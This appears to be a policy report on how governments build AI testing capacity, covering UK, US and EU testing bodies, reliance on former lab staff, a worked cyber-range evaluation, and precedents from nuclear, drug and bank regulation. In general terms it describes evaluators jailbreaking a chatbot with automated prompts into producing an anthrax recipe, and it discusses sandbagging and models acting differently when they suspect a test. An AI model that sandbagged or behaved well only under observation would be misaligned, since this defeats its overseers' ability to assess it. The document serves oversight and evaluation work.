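# Building government AI technical capacity without relying on lab alumni

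## Government AI testing bodies and their dependence on former lab staff

In AI policy, technical capacity is a government's own ability to test AI models, check developers' claims about them and judge the results. Hardly any government had much of it before 2023. The people who understood the most capable general models worked for the frontier labs, the companies that trained them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain and the United States created testing bodies in 2023 and later appointed former employees of these labs (lab alumni) to several of the senior technical posts. Recruiting experienced staff directly from the labs (lateral hiring) is probably the quickest way to build such a body, and it is the baseline for judging every other route.

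### What governments need the capacity for

The most visible use is testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This work is called elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. An evaluator who is bad at it will report that a model is weaker, or safer, than it is.

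Governments also want to check what developers tell them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, told the newspaper. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* promised support for AI verification, a young field concerned with checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

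Governments also need experts to advise ministers and legislators. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists questions that the US government needs experts to answer: how capable a freely downloadable model must be to pose a biological-weapons risk, how far American labs are ahead of Chinese ones, and whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, the White House had to put together a task force within days. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Britain already had AISI to advise it. In November, AISI's directors set out the growing risks for the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion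 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the institute remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

The remaining use is enforcement, so far mainly in Europe. A regulator that fines a company for testing a model badly has to be able to show that the testing was bad.

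### The three bodies in December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of the national testing institutes. It reports funding of £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million, which must cover several years. Including policy and operations staff, AISI's total headcount is well above 100. When the Cooperative AI Foundation hired one of the institute's strategists, it described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October.

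AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham broke up in July 2026. The move required a prime minister's decision but no legislation, which suggests that the institute's legal footing is weak. It has no regulatory powers, and companies show it their models by agreement, so they can refuse. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

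The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in the second half of 2026. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by the AI news outlet Transformer, its duties still had no basis in statute in mid-2026, and no one in the federal government or at the labs was legally required to listen to it.

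Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal programme for upgrading government technology. The "about $15 million" that IFP and Transformer use is the appropriation plus half the loan. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September 2026, so the lower figure, $10 million, is now the safer one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, uses it.

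The same loan explains most of the disagreement over how far the United States lags behind Britain. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. That is almost six times a US figure of $15 million, which matches Transformer's ratio, and nearly nine times a US figure of $10 million, which is close to the "one-eighth" in the Associated Press story. Transformer also says AISI has more than three times the US centre's staff. If that comparison rests on AISI's 100-odd technical staff, the US centre has about 30 people. This is consistent with a $10 million budget, which would pay for 28 technical posts at IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year each, all in, with nothing left over for computing.

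Several proposals would close part of the gap. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need. IFP estimates that a centre able to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it would need $84 million, roughly what Britain already spends.

Unlike the other two bodies, the EU AI Office has legal backing. The European Commission set it up in 2024 within its technology directorate to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that provide them. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office, but the figure includes lawyers, policy officers and people who promote AI adoption, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's technical headcount. There is also no comparable budget figure,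 because the Commission funds the office partly from its general administrative budget and partly from Digital Europe, an EU technology programme.

### Hiring from the labs

Both national institutes rely on lab alumni for their scientific leadership. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, ran the governance team at OpenAI. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, became the centre's head of AI safety, and Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, was very briefly its director.

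The dependence is weaker below and above that layer. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that broke into ChatGPT, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. Adam Beaumont, interim director until the summer of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser and technology founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who signed the November letter with de Zoete, is a career official who has worked on Covid-19 and Ukrainian refugees. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, credits him with leading AISI's technical research and evaluation teams.

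Government testing bodies pay far less than AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. In the United States, IFP's cost model uses an almost identical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, though special authorities allow more for a few senior scientists. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, says that new PhDs often get twice the federal cap in total compensation at an AI company, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. With a cap of $195,200, that is about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $975,000 for a senior researcher. Recruits bear this difference themselves, so the real limit on lateral hiring is the number of people willing to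 take the pay cut.

Federal hiring is also slow. In recent years, agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a post, against an official target of 80, and a security clearance can add months. FAS attributes the Commerce Department's difficulty recruiting to both hiring rules and pay.

Lab staff take much of their pay in shares, which further complicates hiring them. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, and a test of one company's model is plausibly such a matter. An exemption for small holdings covers publicly traded shares, but most lab alumni have held stock in private companies. Recruits can sell their shares, obtain a waiver or stay out of the work, though staying out defeats the purpose of hiring them if the work is testing their former employer's models.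 Officials who sell in order to comply can apply to defer the capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Separately, ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a recent employer for a year unless their agency authorises it. British rules leave more to the department. Civil servants must declare shareholdings that their position could affect and follow the department's instructions on whether to keep them.

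Selling a stake in an AI lab after joining government can mean forgoing a large gain. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, he would have forgone a 225-fold rise, before dilution.

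The argument for recruiting former lab staff rests mostly on knowledge that nobody has written down. Labs keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors, and AISI's researchers do not see how the companies train them. Someone who has done that training has a sense of where models tend to break, which results look too good, and what a developer could have measured but left out of its report. IFP's account of evaluation work suggests where this experience matters. A model's score depends heavily on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find its upper limit. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved the problem, brute-forced it or failed because the question was faulty. A newcomer can learn to do this, but it helps to have a teacher. The other argument is speed, which AISI's record supports.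 Less than three years after its creation, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and it published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It is harder to say how much of that is due to lab alumni. CAISI had them too, yet Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Funding and staff numbers must account for some of the difference.

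The first problem with lateral hiring is supply. Some excellent people will give up most of their income to join, but probably not enough to staff a dozen national institutes at once. Those who do come may not stay. Some at AISI call their time there a "tour of duty", and each departure is a significant loss for a small body. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a continuing advisory role for Leung but no successor as the prime minister's adviser. Lateral hiring also creates a conflict of interest that selling shares does not remove, because a tester who expects to return to the industry has friends there and a reason not to offend it. Suspicion of bias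 is hard to disprove even when it is unfair. There is also a political risk, since recruits are associated with the lab they came from and may suffer if the government falls out with it, as happened at CAISI in 2026.

### The US centre in 2026

Burns became director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month. Fall's career had been in government science, first at the Office of Naval Research, then as director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, and then for three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies. Fall's appointment should have solved any problem that came only from the director's lab background.

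In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, while an executive order gave other agencies the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that its public reports on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

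That month the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, appears to have tested the model only days before. But Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had still not done so by November. By then members of Congress had asked why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

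The November story added that officials at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, so the details deserve some caution. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force, a group with no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

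Throughout, the centre kept testing models, with what Transformer calls some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It had a director from a lab and then one from the federal science agencies, and neither lasted. The staff's expertise did not protect their right to publish or make the government listen to them when it restricted a model they had just examined. Experts without protection or authority can be sidelined wherever they were recruited, so the other routes to building technical capacity carry the same risk.

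Britain is only a partial counterexample. AISI has no regulatory powers either, and its influence comes from its place near the centre of government. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked AISI to publish its November letter, offered its evaluations to AI companies and announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A prime minister who disliked AISI's findings could withdraw most of this support without going to Parliament.

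### Cost, speed and depth

Lateral hiring can be compared with the alternatives on three measures. One is cost per working year, including overheads as well as salary. IFP's figure of $350,000 is a reasonable benchmark for a technical post in the US government, and it applies to both a lab veteran and a promising graduate if both are paid at the top of the ordinary pay scale.

Speed is the time from the decision to build capacity to the first useful work. For a lateral hire, most of that time is spent waiting for the hiring process, the notice period, the clearance and the sale of shares. A fair guess for this wait is four months to a year. The recruit should then be useful almost at once. Other routes may save time on recruitment but lose it afterwards, before their recruits become useful.

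A route's depth is the hardest evaluation task that the people it supplies can do. The easiest task is running a published test and reporting the score. Designing a test for a danger that nobody has measured is harder, and so is eliciting a model's full ability when its developer has trained it to refuse. The hardest task is judging a developer's argument that a model is safe when the government can see only part of the evidence. Lateral hiring can supply people able to do this last task, at least while their knowledge of the labs is fresh.

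## Working out which skills a government evaluation team needs

Most of the work in an evaluation is more ordinary than judging a developer's safety argument, which may be the hardest task a government team faces. The team chooses a harm to test for, arranges access to the model, builds the test, elicits the model's best performance, runs and scores the test, estimates the uncertainty, interprets the result and reports it. Universities, software companies and security agencies already teach most of the skills involved.

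A test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026 is a good worked example. AISI wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended company network without human help, so it built a simulated network, known as a cyber range. The range, called Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

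### Choosing the harm and agreeing access

To choose a harm to test for, a team needs someone who knows how that harm comes about, such as a person who has attacked or defended real networks for hacking, or a microbiologist who knows which steps amateurs usually fail at for biological weapons. The expert has to turn a general worry into a task where evaluators can see whether a model succeeds. AISI worried that a model could carry out a whole attack on a defended organisation, so it measured whether a model could take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems.

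This goal also fits OpenAI's published threshold for "Critical" cyber ability. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The second condition closely matches the Zero Energy test. Degree courses teach the underlying security, biology and chemistry, but people learn what real attackers find difficult mostly by working in a security agency, a specialist firm or a laboratory.

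Agreeing access to a model takes a negotiator, a lawyer and an engineer who knows what to ask for. AISI obtained a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the team could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ability. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that testing ran for four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety documentation for the model on the 17th. A team cannot build a serious test in that time, so it needs to have one ready before the model arrives.

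### Building the test

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Designers had planted a weak route for models to find in each of AISI's earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, so its builders had to defend it roughly as a careful company would. That work requires network engineers and security architects. The team also needs software engineers to connect the model to the network, record what the model does and restore everything before the next run.

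Staff account for nearly all the cost. The median successful run cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the 23 completed runs probably cost about $7,000 altogether. At the US benchmark of $350,000 a year for a technical post, one engineer costs about $146,000 for five months.

Even so, a misconfigured router in the finished network let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version,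 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had money, time, a specialist contractor and the national cyber agency's advice, and the error still got through. A design review cannot catch mistakes that engineers make later, while configuring the equipment. To catch those, a separate team has to attack the finished network from the intended starting point before any model does, and automated checks have to confirm that every connection is open or closed as the design requires. Network engineers do both routinely, and neither requires knowing how a lab trains its models. These checks become more important as models improve, because a model looking for any way in may well find the builders' mistakes too. AISI at least published the error, so readers can discount the result correctly.

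Engineers also seem to be in demand at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Current openings* page lists eight posts, four of which are general expressions of interest. The other four include a senior software engineer for the chemistry and biology team and an engineering lead for the team that studies how AI influences people. Those teams presumably have subject experts already and are short of engineers.

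### Running the test and making sense of the result

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models a goal and no further guidance. It acknowledges that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could each have improved the results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A model's failure is therefore good evidence of its limits only if the elicitation was good. Universities rarely teach elicitation, and most people learn it by doing it. Newcomers can practise with free software such as Inspect, AISI's framework for writing and running evaluations, and on downloadable models that are fairly close in ability to the leading closed ones. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

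Running the test is mostly operations work. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours. If that is typical, they took about 185 hours in total, so AISI must have run some of them in parallel to finish in four days. The team also has to keep the model contained. AISI kept internet access off throughout. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down an agent that exceeds its instructions and strengthening containment before restarting. People who have worked in a company's security operations centre have done most of this before when dealing with intruders.

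Scoring was easy in this case because a model either gained control of the research systems or did not. Written answers are harder to score. If a model produces instructions for growing a pathogen, a biologist has to grade them, and a second biologist should grade a sample to check that the grading is consistent.

The statistics are simple but easy to get wrong. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. The model succeeded in the other 11, so its success rate is 100% if AISI excludes the interrupted run and 92% if AISI counts it as a failure. Excluding it is reasonable, but a careful team writes down its rule for invalid runs before seeing any results. Even twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate a little under 80%. More importantly, all the runs used the same network, so repeating them gives very little evidence of how the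 models would do on a different one. A statistician from a hospital or a national statistics office would spot these problems.

Interpreting results takes more judgement. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Irregular, an outside company that tests models, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings may well be compatible, since the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody watching for intruders, so it could not show whether a model would escape the notice of human defenders. Its builders had turned off one standard Windows protection because it worked badly with their virtual machines, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra hardly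 better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with scores of 52% and 51%. An experienced security practitioner would ask about these differences before deciding whether the two evaluators disagree.

The last step, reporting, partly involves choosing which number to put first. Several accounts led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also points out that some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, even though passing a test and building one are different tasks. A good science writer can prevent this sort of confusion, and public guidance exists too. The trade publication Executive Gov reported on a draft from CAISI, as the US centre was then called, about designing and reporting automated benchmarks,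 which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores.

### Measuring how much AI helps people

AISI's test had no human attackers, so it did not measure how much the models could help an attacker. Evaluators call this uplift, the difference between how well people do a harmful task with an AI model and without one. In November 2026 CAISSI published a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. SI stands for super intelligence, the term the centre now uses for advanced AI.

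Measuring uplift is ordinary experimental science, and the natural method is a randomised trial like those used to test drugs. Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill, give a random half of them the model and the other half only ordinary internet access, and set everyone the same task. Graders who do not know who had the model then mark the results. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

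Most of the difficulties are familiar. If 20% of people succeed unaided, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Finding no difference with only ten people per group is very weak evidence that none exists. In biology, the task must also be a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe with similar techniques, and a biologist has to judge how closely it resembles the dangerous version.

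Clinical trials units, psychology departments and public health agencies have many people who can run such a study. They would need help from an AI specialist mainly with elicitation, because participants who use the model badly will make it look less helpful than it is. AISI has already run related large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds, which were published in Science.

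### What is hard to learn outside a lab

Experience with very large training runs is the scarcest expertise. An evaluator needs some of it to judge whether a surprising score reflects a real jump in ability or test answers that leaked into the training data. It also helps in judging whether further training could make a pre-release test out of date, and whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only made the model less likely to use it. Evaluators can learn much of this on a small scale through public research. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the code, data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and a university group can train a small model and watch its abilities develop. But a university group cannot afford a frontier training run, and labs seldom publish full accounts of failed runs.

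Evaluators also need to know what internal evidence exists so they can request it. They can learn some of this from published safety documents. In an overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI described monitoring complete records of the model's work, including its written reasoning. It also described an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model, and repeat tests against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that had worked before. A government team could ask what the monitoring flagged, what result would have blocked internal use, and whether any old jailbreak still worked. Outsiders can also compare several labs' documents to find tests that one company reports and another leaves out. Lab alumni still have an advantage with evidence that no company has mentioned publicly.

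The remaining problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. This matters less when a model succeeds at something difficult, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it got into the research systems, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might be holding back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of whether a model behaves well are the least reliable, since a model that suspects it is being watched can behave well just for the test.

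Public research offers some ways to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may suspect a test without writing that down. They can also run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and compare the model's behaviour. With access to the model's internal workings, researchers can try to suppress the signals associated with suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. A government team can learn all these methods on downloadable models, but it needs the developer's cooperation to use the last one on a closed model. No lab has a reliable solution either, so hiring from one probably helps less with this problem than with understanding training.

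### Where to find each skill

The ratings below are rough judgements of how easily a government could find each skill in six places. "Good" means suitable people are fairly common there, "some" means a minority of people there would be suitable, and "little" means hardly any would be. The national laboratories are the US Energy Department's research centres, and independent evaluators are organisations, such as Irregular, that belong neither to government nor to the developer.

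| Skill | Career officials | Universities | Security agencies | National laboratories | Independent evaluators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating access | Good | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Software engineering | Some | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Network security | Little | Some | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Biology and chemistry | Some | Good | Some | Good | Some | Some |
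| Statistics and experimental design | Good | Good | Some | Good | Some | Good |
| Elicitation | Little | Some | Some | Some | Good | Good |
| Training small models | Little | Good | Some | Good | Some | Good |
| Behaviour of very large training runs | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Good |
| Knowing what internal evidence to request | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some | Good |
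| Telling whether a model is responding to a test | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some |

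## How nuclear, drug and financial regulators built their own scientific staff

Most of the skills evaluators need exist outside the frontier labs, but a government still has to recruit people with those skills, train them and keep them long enough to be useful. American regulators have done this for decades in nuclear power, medicines and banking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the bank regulators all hire some people from the industries they oversee, but they also train many who have never worked in them.

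### Nuclear power

Most of the first employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Congress gave the AEC both jobs in 1954, when the agency already ran the nuclear weapons programme. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's official history, concludes that the two jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

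The AEC had capable engineers and sometimes overrode them. It allowed a group of utilities to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its own committee of reactor experts. In the 1960s it moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to breeder development. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test model was very different from a real reactor, so the results did not prove that real systems were flawed. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

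It was also short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while the licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had four to five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in *Public Law 93-438* (1974), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. According to the NRC's *Annual Report 1975*, it had 2,006 staff by the end of June and 2,199 by December, and about half of the professionals had advanced degrees. The NRC inherited most of its staff from the AEC, which had taken 20 years to assemble them. Its budget was $148 million in its first fiscal year and $222 million in its second. The second-year budget is roughly $1.3 billion in today's money, compared with about $10 million for the US AI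 testing centre.

The 1974 law also required the NRC to have a research office. Much of the office's work was on computer programs that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident and experiments that check those predictions. This let the NRC test a company's safety argument without relying on the company's calculations. National laboratories did much of the experimental work, but the NRC chose the questions and controlled the budget, so officials promoting a new reactor could no longer divert the money.

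A large, well-qualified staff can still study the wrong kind of accident. Regulators and industry had assumed a serious loss of cooling would probably start with a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open instead. The operators misread what was happening and cut the emergency water to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

Investigators recommended better technical training for the NRC's own staff. In 1980 the NRC moved its training centre to Chattanooga, Tennessee, the only place in the country where its staff could practise on control-room simulators for every plant design. A federal power company owned the simulators, and the NRC rented time on them before buying its own. GAO's *Facility Relocation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 25 staff at the centre, 18 of them instructors, and four simulators. One required sequence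 of courses took five weeks in a classroom and two on a simulator. Fewer than a quarter of the agency's 2,800 staff had to take technical training.

Fifteen of the 18 instructors would also be eligible to retire by 2003. The NRC had no plan for replacing them, although GAO thought that more than 1,200 of its employees might have the right knowledge to teach.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

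In the mid-1970s, NRC inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the reactors, so they had to trust much of what the owners told them. The AEC had begun a trial of inspectors based at or near the plants in 1974. *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau 1977) recommended putting inspectors on site full time, and the commission agreed.

Staffing the programme took several years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports 20 resident inspectors in 1978. By September 1979 the NRC had 40 on site, short of its target of 49 partly because the Three Mile Island accident had taken people away. It then planned for 157 by the end of fiscal year 1980, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating plant.

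The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. According to the NRC, some served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry and some came straight from college. All of them train at the agency and must satisfy a board of at least three people, who test how they would handle situations they are likely to meet. They take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years.

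An inspector's typical day might include reading the control-room log, watching a repair, checking whether the operator has fixed an earlier problem and talking to employees who are worried about safety. Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors an office and immediate access. Because inspectors live near the people they inspect, they have to disclose existing relationships with plant staff, are discouraged from socialising with them, and can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

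The nuclear industry pays for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) work. A 1990 law required the NRC to recover approximately its whole budget from the companies it licenses, though Congress has since exempted some activities. Companies pay an hourly rate, a little over $300 in the mid-2020s, for work on their own applications, and licensees also pay an annual fee. The NRC is still not financially independent, because Congress has to approve its budget each year.

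### Drug reviewers

FDA reviewers both read and redo a drug company's analysis of its clinical trials, while regulators in most other countries mainly read it. The company submits records for each patient, including test results, doses, side effects and the date and reason if the patient dropped out. An FDA statistician first tries to reproduce the company's main result, then checks whether it holds under reasonable changes to the analysis, such as counting dropouts differently or excluding one hospital with unusually good results. A medical reviewer reads individual cases, especially deaths, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites to compare the original records with the submitted data.

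The FDA's review of the diabetes drug Avandia shows that raw data can help a regulator ask better questions, though its first answers may still be wrong. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical reviewer, went through individual case records from a large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. He found at least a dozen patients with apparent heart problems that the trial had not counted. A summary table could not have shown these omissions. But when researchers at Duke University later reassessed the trial's outcomes, their results were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013.

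Around 1990, the FDA did not have enough people to review drug applications quickly. Drug companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS, complained about waits of more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six.

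The fees were to raise $327 million over five years and pay for about 600 additional staff. In the final year they were worth $84 million, or $140,000 for each of those posts, though they also paid for computers and other costs. That is nearly $290,000 in today's money, not far below the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post in AI. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO audit. Better management and clearer applications probably helped too.

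Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if ordinary public funding for drug review stays above a set level, which makes it harder for Congress to replace public money with company money. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which cares a great deal about speed. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in the first year and about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026.

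### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline set by Congress with drugs it approved earlier or later. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the other 216.

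Drug difficulty can't easily explain the whole pattern, even if difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause trouble. According to Psychiatric Times, the comparison group included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline. If difficulty were the only cause, those drugs should have done worst. Still, the percentages represent only 21 drugs with severe problems, 14 of them approved near a deadline, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would change the result considerably.

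FDA staff made a similar point in a letter to the journal. They disputed some of the data and reported that the association weakened or disappeared in their own analysis. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that the pattern was real. Carpenter also accepted that nobody could tell whether two more months would have made a difference for any particular drug.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found the same bunching of approvals before deadlines, and again found more safety problems among the drugs approved then. They counted safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. Economists who studied the length of the review, rather than its closeness to the deadline, found no association with serious side effects after controlling for the drug's novelty and how quickly it reached the American market. Both findings could be true, because more reviewers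 can make a review faster without making it worse, while a fixed date can still cause a rush at the end.

The evidence that deadlines caused harm is suggestive, while the evidence that fees sped up reviews is much stronger. This suggests that the safest design for an AI testing fee would fund the agency without setting a hard deadline for its final decision. A deadline for telling the company about problems would put some pressure on the agency without forcing it to approve anything.

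### Bank examiners

Bank regulators have perhaps the clearest career ladder of the three. The main federal ones are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. They hire many examiners soon after university and train them for about three to five years before commissioning them (certifying that they can lead an examination).

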